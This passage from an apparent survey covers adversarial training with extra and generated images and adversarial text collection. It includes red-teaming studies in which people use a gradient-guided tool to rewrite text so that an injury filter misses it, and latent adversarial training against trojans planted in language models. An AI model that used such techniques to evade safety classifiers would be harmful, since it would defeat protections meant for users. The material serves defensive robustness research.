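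Carmon and colleagues call their method robust self-training. It works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled pictures.
2. Use this network to guess labels for the extra pictures (pseudo-labels).
3. Train a new network for robustness on both sets together.

The labelling network only has to be accurate on clean pictures, so it doesn't matter that an attacker could easily fool it. For step 3 they used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with the loss

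$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, KL measures how much two such lists differ, and β, which they set to 6, weights the second term. PGD approximates the maximum.

Carmon and colleagues also tried a version with noise in place of the adversary. It replaces the maximum with an average over Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, and the trained network classifies by majority vote, as in randomized smoothing. The table gives accuracy in percent under a tuned PGD attack for the adversarial version and certified accuracy for the noise version. SVHN's extra images have real labels, so Carmon and colleagues could compare real labels with pseudo-labels on that dataset.

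| Data and training | L∞ budget | Original pictures | Extra pictures, pseudo-labels | Extra pictures, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 54.1 | 62.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 2/255 | 58.6 | 63.8 | – |
| SVHN, adversarial | 4/255 | 75.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| SVHN, noise | 2/255 | 65.0 | 69.7 | 70.0 |

Extra images added 8 to 11 points with adversarial training and about 5 with noise, which shows that extra data helps both. The budgets and tests differ, so these figures don't show that it helps adversarial training more.

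The SVHN runs are well matched, with the same network and 98,000 updates each. The CIFAR-10 runs are less well matched, because the 54.1% comes from a run with different settings that Carmon and colleagues stopped early. Training on 50,000 images with the robust self-training settings gave only 50.8%, as the network overfitted. The published TRADES network, which is slightly larger, scored 55.4%, so a gain of seven to eight points is a fair estimate.

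Real labels added only 0.4 points on SVHN, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images. Carmon and colleagues prove that, in the two-cloud model, unlabelled examples can similarly replace the additional labelled ones that robustness requires, up to a constant factor. In the earlier case with 10,000 coordinates, the classifier built from one labelled example mislabels 0.004% of clean inputs, so it would almost certainly label 24 new inputs correctly. Averaging all 25 examples then gives a classifier that tolerates a budget of 0.86 instead of 0.25.

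The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use labels, so it can be applied to the extra pictures without pseudo-labels. Doing this reached only 56.5% on CIFAR-10, against 62.5% with pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels evidently matter, but they don't have to be very good. When the labelling network was trained with 8,000 labels instead of 50,000, robust self-training still matched the best network trained on the fully labelled set, and with 2,000 labels it was about two points worse. These results slightly understate the need for labels, because the classifier that selected the 500,000 extra pictures used all 50,000 labels.

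*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested the same idea independently. It also took extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, but selected them partly by search keyword. According to Carmon and colleagues, the best networks from the two projects were within about a point of each other under the same attack.

### Relevant and irrelevant pictures

Carmon and colleagues also mixed their extra pictures with random ones from the same collection, few of which show any of the ten classes, keeping the total at 500,000. With only random pictures, adversarial training gained almost nothing and noise training got worse. With half of the pictures relevant, both improved noticeably, and with 80% relevant they did about as well as with the full selected set. More data therefore helps little unless the pictures resemble those in the test.

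Gains also shrink as the number of pictures grows. A random fifth of the 500,000 pictures gave about half of the improvement. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra pictures added 1.83 points. In the same paper, a set of 500,000 rebuilt by a similar procedure gained 0.71 points over the original selection, so the choice of pictures matters as well as the number. The supply is limited because pictures further down the confidence ranking are less likely to show a CIFAR-10 class.

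### Recovering clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and extra data recovers part of the loss. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the TRADES network was 84.9% accurate and the network from robust self-training was 89.7% accurate. Ordinary training on the same 550,000 images used for robust self-training gave 96.4%.

The regression example in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* suggests why adding data helps adversarial training. Its inputs lie along a line, and an ordinary fit finds that line from a few labelled points. A robust fit has to stay level around each training point, so it forms a staircase that can be far from the line between training points. With more points, the staircase follows the line closely. The ordinary fit can label the added points because it is accurate on clean inputs.

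Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training removes the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in linear regression. It reaches the lowest possible robust error without raising the clean error above that of ordinary training, because the pseudo-labels pull the robust model towards the ordinary model's predictions. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training beat plain adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy for every number of labelled pictures they tried. In deep networks, however, the extra pictures have so far only reduced the conflict.

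### Robust overfitting

In long adversarial training runs, robust accuracy on test images often peaks early and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports this robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, with both L∞ and L2 budgets. The problem is rare in ordinary training, which practitioners therefore usually run for as long as they can.

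The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which saves the version of the network that was most robust on a separate set of images during training. Rice and colleagues report that early stopping alone matched the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training. An overfitted baseline can therefore make any new method look good, including one that adds data.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured how extra pictures affect robust overfitting. The pictures came from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Generated pictures made up 70% of each batch in the runs that used them. Every run used the same network and processed 50,000 pictures per pass for 400 passes, so the updates and compute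 were also the same. This makes the comparison one of the cleanest tests of how the number of distinct pictures matters. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated pictures | With early stopping | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

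Without generated images, the network's accuracy peaked after 91 epochs and then fell by nine points. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminated this overfitting. It also raised accuracy with early stopping by ten points, so the benefit goes beyond preventing overfitting.

Using more than a million generated images brought little further gain, partly because 400 training passes are too few to make use of them. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 passes made the network slightly worse.

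### Ordinary augmentation

Most image training already uses randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. Stronger augmentation doesn't require collecting or generating new pictures, but by itself it has mostly failed to prevent overfitting. Rice and colleagues tested several kinds of augmentation and regularization and found none that clearly beat early stopping. Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which blanks out a random part of the picture, and AutoAugment, which applies a tuned mixture of changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Cutout raised the robust accuracy of an overfitted network from 47.5% to 51.2%, still lower than with early stopping, and with AutoAugment it was 47.4%.

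Augmentation can work when combined with weight averaging, which replaces the network's final parameters with a running average over recent updates. Wang and colleagues credit this finding to Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) and note that augmentation helped less when extra real pictures were available. In their own tests, they added five stronger kinds of augmentation to training with a million generated pictures. Accuracy was between 62.8% and 63.3%, compared with 63.35% for shifts and mirroring alone. One of the five, IDBH, was designed for adversarial training and had been the best of them without extra pictures. This suggests that generated pictures already fix most of the weakness that augmentation addresses.

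### Samples from a Gaussian fitted to each class

Augmented copies stay close to the original pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Sven Gowal and colleagues argue that extra examples should instead come from roughly the same distribution as the training set without duplicating it. To test this with a very crude generator, they fitted a Gaussian to the 5,000 training pictures of each CIFAR-10 class and drew 100,000 samples per class.

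This differs from Gaussian augmentation, though both use normal random numbers. A noisy copy of picture xᵢ and a sample for class c come from

$$\mathcal{N}(x_i,\sigma^2I)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{N}(m_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where m_c is the average picture of the class and Σ_c is its covariance matrix, which describes how pixel values vary together across the class. The noisy copy is an old frog with specks on it. The sample is a very rough attempt at a new frog and need not resemble any particular training picture. It looks extremely blurry, presumably because the covariance matrix captures the smooth, low-frequency variation that dominates natural pictures but not the arrangement of edges.

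Gowal and colleagues used these samples in adversarial training and varied the share of real images in each batch. Robust accuracy improved at every share between 50% and 90%, and most at 80%, where it was 0.93 points higher than with real images alone. Below 50% it dropped, because the network trained mostly on blurry samples.

It is surprising that such poor images help at all, even by one point. Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which training on generated images works as well as training on the real source. The network that supplies the pseudo-labels must be accurate on realistic images. If the robust network has limited capacity, the generated images must also follow the same distribution as real ones. If its capacity is unlimited, the generator only needs to have some probability of producing every realistic image and never produce an adversarial example for the labelling network.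 Blurry samples meet the requirement about adversarial examples fairly well, because random draws almost never fall in an adversarial direction.

Better generators help much more. Gowal and colleagues compared four types and found that images from an early diffusion model were closest to the real data. Adversarial training with these images reached 66.10%, compared with previous bests of 57.14% using only CIFAR-10's training set and 65.87% using extra real images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators have since withdrawn that collection because it contained offensive images, so generated images can also serve as a replacement.

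### New pictures without new information

A generator trained on 50,000 pictures has no other information about frogs or ships, so the lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to this method too. In their two-cloud model, generated data would be useless, because averaging many samples from the fitted clouds gives the same classifier as averaging the original examples.

For photographs, a method with suitable built-in assumptions can avoid this bound. A diffusion model has such assumptions, and training on its samples passes them on to the classifier. The samples also make it much harder for the classifier to memorize its training set under attack. The experiments do not show how much each effect contributes.

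Generated images seem to help much more when the generator has learned from extra data. Wang and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with small images. Without generated images, robust accuracy was 21.6%. Adding a million images from a diffusion model trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised it to 23.4%, while adding a million from a model trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. All three runs used the same network design, batch size and number of epochs. The two runs with generated images used different proportions of real images in each batch, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about eight points.

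### From 57% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows how the best results changed as generated images became better and more numerous. All figures are for the standard budget of 8/255. The first three rows use the same 70-layer design, and the last uses a 94-layer one.

| Source of the result | Generated pictures | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits* | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
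| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 500 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Wang and colleagues improved on the 2021 result with half as many pictures, mainly by using a newer diffusion model. The usual measure of picture quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better ones. To isolate the effect of quality, they generated a million pictures with different numbers of denoising steps and trained the same 28-layer network on each set. Robust accuracy was 57.8% at an FID of 35.5, 62.8% at 2.5 and 63.35% at 1.8. Even the worst set was better than no generated pictures, though most of the benefit required good ones. Generating pictures for a chosen class, instead of labelling them afterwards, added about 0.9 points.

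Bartoldson and colleagues used 100 million pictures from each of three generators, which means that many of the 500 million were repeats. They also mixed in one real picture for every seven generated ones. Another of their networks reached 71.7% with generated pictures alone, so real pictures seem to be unnecessary once the generator has trained on them.

### Data, network size and compute

To find out what limits robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which mixes clean and adversarial performance:

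$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. Both B and E depend on the FID.

The best way to spend more compute is to increase the network's size (N) and the amount of data (D) at about the same rate if the training images are good, but to put most of the extra compute into a larger network if they are very poor. By this standard, the best network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it trained on. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.6%, almost a percentage point higher than theirs.

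Further gains take much more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues report that training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ for the best network of Wang and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took over 10²¹, so three more points of robust accuracy required at least five times the compute.

Better generated images would lower the floor, but it is unclear by how much. Going from images with an FID of 1.76 to perfect ones lowers it from 0.56 to 0.48 under one version of the formula, and from 0.55 to 0.52 under another.

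Even with unlimited perfect pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because they extrapolate by a factor of four billion from the largest run behind the formula, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. They also assume the same training method and network design, and a better method would follow a different curve. But the formula does show fairly convincingly that simply scaling up the current method is a very slow way to improve.

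### Attacked pictures that people misread

The predicted limit may be partly due to the test. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these attacked pictures. On average, the three people were 25 percentage points less accurate on them than on the clean versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the right answer, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognizable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn an object of another class.

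If people also classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit for networks. That assumption favours people, and so does the attack, which targeted the network. There were only three participants, all from the research team, so the agreement between the two figures could easily be a coincidence.

Invalid pictures account for only 28% of the network's failures. Without them, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and people's would be 96.5%. The network still fails on 1,902 attacked pictures that at least some people can read, so flaws in the test are not yet the main obstacle to higher accuracy. Preliminary results indicate that training attacks also produce invalid pictures, which may teach the network wrong labels.

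### Results from 2026

Progress on the standard CIFAR-10 test seems to have slowed since 2024. In 2026, Stalder and colleagues described a network with random preprocessing that only roughly matched the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations, which are partly robust. This consistently improved adversarial training across several data sets.

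Higher robust accuracy does not necessarily make a classifier safer to use. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested many forms of adversarial training on classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made the network's uncertainty a worse predictor of its mistakes. Such a network makes fewer errors under attack, but a system that uses its uncertainty to filter out errors may miss more of those that remain.

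## Text written to fool a model against the same amount of ordinary text

A sentence is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can add Gaussian noise to it or move it a small step along a gradient. Language models convert each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a trainer can perturb those numbers, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. To attack a model with actual text, an attacker has to swap, add or delete words.

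This also changes what counts as an adversarial example. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that people can always see a difference between two different sentences, though two different pictures can look identical to them. The budget ε therefore has no direct equivalent in text. Depending on their purpose, attackers instead require that the new text keep its meaning, stay grammatical, change few characters or avoid looking suspicious. A one-word edit can easily change the meaning, as when "winter's" replaces "summer's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

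A program can produce adversarial text by swapping words in existing examples and keeping the old labels, much as FGSM and PGD do with pictures. People can also write new examples while watching the model's answers and trying to make it fail. These writers supply the correct answers too, so their examples contain new information, unlike adversarial copies of pictures. The natural control is an equal number of ordinary examples by similar writers who don't see a model's answers.

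### Swapping words automatically

A sentence with m words and n possible replacements for each has (n + 1)^m versions, as Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) note in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. With 20 words and ten replacements each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰, far too many to try, so attacks test only some of them. TextFooler (2019) finds the words whose removal affects the model's answer most and replaces them with words of similar meaning until the answer changes.

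The copied labels are often doubtful. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", but the review kept its positive label. Morris and colleagues asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28. When they tightened the attack until people generally agreed that the meaning was the same, its success rate on sentences from film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

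To test whether training on these examples helps, Morris and colleagues attacked 9,595 film-review sentences. The original attack produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter one produced 825. They added each set to the original sentences and trained BERT, a language model from 2018, with five random seeds per data set. Neither set changed robustness significantly, but robustness varied considerably between seeds and even between passes through the data. One earlier paper had reported a gain from such training and another had found none. Morris and colleagues suspect that the gain came from training only one network on each data set and happening to get a good one. They made their adversarial examples only once, so their experiment does not test full adversarial training.

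Altinisik and colleagues generated new word swaps during training, using three different attacks. They also tested two methods that alter text but aren't designed to fool the model, which makes them the closest thing to random noise. Back-translation translates a review into another language and back. SSMBA hides some words and uses a language model to fill the gaps. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks on BERT (lower is better) and the training time on the longer reviews.

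| Training | Short reviews | Long reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 1.3 |
| Adversarial swaps, A2T | 56.1% | 59.5% | 26.7 |
| Adversarial swaps, A2T with a language model | 57.2% | 49.2% | 24.9 |
| Adversarial swaps, BERT-Attack | 56.1% | 52.6% | 24.9 |
| SSMBA | 60.3% | 61.0% | 1.9 |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 3.5 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that adversarial word swaps give better robustness than non-adversarial augmentation. Their figures support this for SSMBA but not for back-translation, which was the best method on long reviews and within half a point of the best on short ones, in about a seventh of the training time. Adversarial swaps kept an advantage against some attacks. For example, an attack called PSO succeeded on 42.8% of long reviews after back-translation but on only 30.2% after training with BERT-Attack. (Perturbing the embeddings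 with PGD raised accuracy on clean reviews but gave little or no protection against word swaps.)

Training on paraphrases made without using the model can therefore protect about as well as training on text found by searching for its mistakes, whereas random pixel noise as large as the attacker's changes gave almost no protection. The reason may be that word-swap attacks draw on a limited set of near-synonyms, and a back-translated review will often contain some of them. Random rotations of pictures also worked fairly well, perhaps for a similar reason.

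### Questions written with and without a model to fool

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment with text written by people. The model gets a short passage and a question, and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer it. Workers saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions about it, with answers.

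Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned the 741 question writers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and writers in the first two groups earned $0.15 more for each question that the model got wrong. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages.

For BERT and ELECTRA separately, the experimenters then built three training sets of equal size:

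1. The first set contains every question that fooled the model.
2. The second contains the same number of questions per passage, drawn at random from the group that tried to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded.
3. The third also contains the same number per passage, drawn at random from the group that saw no model.

Each set has 11,330 questions for BERT and roughly 14,600 for ELECTRA. The second set lets researchers separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

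Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa ten times on each set. The table covers the questions collected with BERT. It gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected one, averaged over three existing adversarial test sets ("Adv.") and over 12 other test sets ("Other").

| Training questions | BERT, Adv. | BERT, Other | RoBERTa, Adv. | RoBERTa, Other | ELECTRA, Adv. | ELECTRA, Other |
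|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| Tried to fool BERT | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 | 20.6 | 35.9 |

On the 12 other test sets, all three models did best on average after training on ordinary questions. For BERT, the advantage was statistically significant on nine of the 12. On the adversarial test sets, RoBERTa gained about nine points from adversarial questions. BERT and ELECTRA gained only two to three points there, and only from the random selection.

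On DROP, one of the 12 sets, RoBERTa instead scored higher after training on questions that fooled BERT (34.1%) than after training on ordinary ones (24.4%). DROP's creators also collected its questions adversarially, and it tests numerical reasoning, which was more common in samples of the questions that fooled BERT than in samples of ordinary ones.

The questions that fooled BERT were worse training data than randomly selected adversarial questions in 44 of 45 comparisons. One likely reason is that they cover the subject unevenly. Of the 1,130 questions held out from each set, 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about other things, and a model trained on the questions that fooled BERT saw few about dates.

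Wrong labels may be another reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. If a writer marks the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the question counts as having fooled the model, so selecting questions that fooled the model probably also selects for wrong labels.

Adversarial questions were more useful as an addition to existing data. RoBERTa trained on 23,100 existing questions averaged 26.7% on the adversarial test sets and 46.6% on the others. Adding 11,330 new questions changed this as follows:

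| Added questions | Adversarial test sets | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Tried to fool BERT | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary | 28.7% | 47.7% |

Compared with ordinary data, the random selection gave the full ten-point gain on adversarial questions and lowered scores elsewhere by less than one point. Anyone who collects adversarial text for training should probably keep the failed attempts as well.

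### Twenty rounds instead of one

The writers in that experiment faced a model that never changed, whereas PGD training always attacks the current network. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether updating the model makes a difference. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. One statement from the last round, about a passage on the physicist Michael Faraday, was "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts."

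Each round had three steps:

1. Workers write 550 statements about ten fixed passages, see the model's answer to each, and earn a bonus for every valid one that fools it.
2. Other workers label the statements without seeing the writer's answer. A statement stays in only if all three labellers agree, or four out of five.
3. The experimenters train the model on everything collected so far and use the new version in the next round.

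The experiment ran for 20 rounds, alongside two controls of the same length. In one control writers saw no model, and in the other they faced the original model throughout. Each method produced 11,000 statements. After the label checks, 7,684 ordinary statements remained, along with 7,102 written against the fixed model and 6,911 written against the updated one. The difference in size, if anything, favours ordinary data, which had about 11% more examples than the updated-model set.

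The test used 979 statements that researchers had written about the same passages without a model. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. After that, accuracy with ordinary data levelled off, while accuracy with adversarial data kept rising. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool the updated model was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on data collected against the fixed model scored between these two, and all of these differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

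Wallace and colleagues attribute the slow start to adversarial examples being so difficult and varied that a model can't learn much from a small number of them. Statements written to fool the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for ordinary ones, and their grammar became more complex from round to round. They also contained fewer shortcuts. A model that saw the statement without the passage guessed correctly on 69.7% of them, compared with 75.4% of ordinary examples.

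Each adversarial example costs about twice as much as an ordinary one because it takes longer to write and check. The same money could have funded about 40 rounds of ordinary collection. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial collection better value in the long run, since more ordinary data had stopped helping much.

The advantage partly depends on the model. A different model, ALBERT, trained on the finished data sets, reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. ALBERT therefore made 16% fewer errors with the updated-model data than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for the earlier model. On two existing test sets with unrelated passages, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy as no extra training.

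This last result helps reconcile the experiment with the one on question answering. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage and tested on other data sets. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 statements per passage and found an advantage only on new statements about the same passages. The number of rounds can't fully explain the difference, because even the data written against a fixed model eventually beat ordinary data. Thorough coverage of a narrow subject, along with stricter checks on the labels, may matter as much as updating the model.

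### A filter for injuries in stories

An average score is less informative when a single failure could do serious harm. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, studied a harmless stand-in for such a case. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A separate classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury, defined to include death and illness.

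They trained four classifiers on 166,210 labelled snippets each. The baseline used only ordinary snippets, selected to contain more injuries than usual. The other classifiers added three kinds of adversarial snippets one after another, and each addition replaced an equal number of ordinary ones:

- 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote by hand against the classifier
- 12,514 paraphrases of such snippets, which the language model GPT-3 produced and the classifier accepted as harmless (human labellers judged 21% of them injurious)
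- 4,904 snippets that contractors rewrote with the help of a tool

The tool uses the gradient to highlight the words that most affect the classifier's score and suggests plausible replacements, ranked by how much they lower the score. A person makes sure that the text still describes an injury.

Adversarial snippets made up 11% of the final training set. The comparison matches the total number of snippets well, but not the mix of labels. About 10% of the ordinary snippets described an injury, against 62% of the tool-assisted ones, so the final set contained roughly 21,000 injurious snippets instead of 17,000. Some of the benefit could come from those extra injuries, although the trainers reduced the imbalance by repeating injurious snippets up to five times. All four classifiers also trained with small perturbations of the input, so even the baseline had some training of this kind.

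Ziegler and colleagues then set a very strict threshold, so that the filter rejected any continuation that scored above about 0.2%. This also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. People who compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones rated the two about equally good.

On 100,033 new snippets from the usual source, 2,447 of which described an injury, the baseline missed two injuries and the three adversarially trained classifiers missed three, two and two. Replacing ordinary data with adversarial data did no visible harm, but there were too few misses to show a benefit. Two misses out of 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

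The difference appeared when people tried to fool the classifiers. Contractors with the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline and 26 minutes in the final classifier. Without the tool, the averages were 20 minutes for the baseline and 44 for the final classifier, though the second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67. In the main test with the tool, contractors worked on a randomly assigned classifier each day and didn't know which one it was, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain the result.

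Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so adversarial training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, though the evidence is weak because one researcher rated just ten examples per classifier. The worst example in the baseline's sample revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in the final classifier's sample only implied that someone's father had died.

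The training and test attacks were of the same kind, which favours adversarial training. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with different strategies from the contractors', they found failures that involved direct injury. Doubling the search time is also a modest gain, because the filter is supposed to prevent every failure and a person could still defeat it with half an hour of work.

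The experiment had no equivalent of random noise. GPT-3's paraphrases might have served as one, but the researchers discarded every one that the classifier rejected as injurious. Training on an equal number of unselected paraphrases would have shown whether the selection mattered, a question raised by the good results from back-translation.

The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to make far fewer mistakes but to face the same basic problem, since they too would fail to understand some things that people understand. A similar experiment on a chat model could replace part of its ordinary safety data with an equal number of attacks from a red team, people whose job is to make the model misbehave. Both training sets would need the same mix of labels, and the test would need to include a kind of attack found in neither set.

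## Adversarial against random perturbation inside language models

Researchers can perturb the numbers inside a language model instead of its text. This lets them compare a model trained on worst-case perturbations with one trained on random perturbations of the same length, as with pictures.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then transforms these numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The numbers passed from one layer to the next are called hidden activations.

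To perturb a model at a chosen layer, we can split it into f, which computes the activations up to that layer, and g, which computes the output from them. Adding a perturbation δ to the activations gives the output g(f(x) + δ). *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) treats perturbing the embeddings as the special case where f only looks up embeddings.

The desired output y stays fixed, just as a noisy copy of a picture keeps the original's label. The budget limits the length of the perturbation δ. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) gives each token in the prompt its own L2 budget, between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding.

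Latent adversarial training searches for the worst δ in the hidden activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write its objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the training text through f and record the activations.
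2. Use PGD on these activations, instead of on pixels, to find a δ within the budget that raises the loss on the desired output.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss.

The noise control skips the search and draws a random δ of the same length:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta_i\|=\varepsilon}\, L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

As with images, a small random perturbation typically changes the loss √n times less than a perturbation of the same size along the gradient, where n is the number of activations perturbed. For a single token in a model with 4,096 activations per token, the change is typically 64 times smaller.

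Casper and colleagues perturb activations because they think some failures are hard to trigger with text but easy to trigger from inside the model, where the activations represent concepts more compactly. They do not expect real attackers to have access to the activations, but training against such perturbations could remove a failure that nobody has found yet. However, some perturbations create activations that no text can produce, so training may also target failures that could never happen. To limit this, they keep every activation within the range seen in the current batch.

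There is no standard budget. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an L2 limit of 6.0 and 16 attack steps, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 and eight steps. These limits are hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of activations, which differs between models and layers. The first paper uses each perturbation for four parameter updates and the second for two, so in both the attack raises the compute per update only about fivefold.

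### Failures absent from training

Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training, adversarial training on the input (the embeddings, for text) and random latent perturbation. They first corrupted some of each model's training data to plant eight trojans, or hidden faults. Then they continued training each model on clean data with one of the three methods and tested it on clean data, the trojans, and attacks or harmful text that this training had not included.

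The random perturbations had the same norm as the latent adversarial ones. Casper and colleagues ran every method with several perturbation sizes and saved the model at many points during training. The table shows which method produced the saved models with the best trade-offs between clean and robust performance.

| Task and model | Unseen attacks or harmful text | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | Latent adversarial | Latent adversarial |
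| Detecting injuries in text, DeBERTa | Latent adversarial, for balanced trade-offs | Latent adversarial, for balanced trade-offs |
| Writing text, Llama-2-7B, Anthropic data | All about equal | Latent ahead of input |
| Writing text, Llama-2-7B, BeaverTails data | Latent ahead of input | Input ahead of latent |

On ImageNet, latent training beat the random control at every level of clean accuracy. It also improved the overall trade-off by 68% more than input training did, both for 18 unseen kinds of attack and for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage over input training was only 1.5%.

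The injury detector used data from Ziegler and colleagues, with their human-written adversarial snippets as the unseen attacks. Here, latent training improved the trade-off by only about 1% more than input training. It did best where clean and robust performance were both fairly high, but elsewhere the other methods, including random perturbation, sometimes matched or beat it.

Each pair of answers in the Anthropic data contains one that people preferred and one they rejected. All three methods gave nearly the same trade-off between learning to write preferred answers and forgetting how to write rejected ones. This is only weak evidence for random perturbation, because the two kinds of answer were apparently so similar that no method could learn one without the other.

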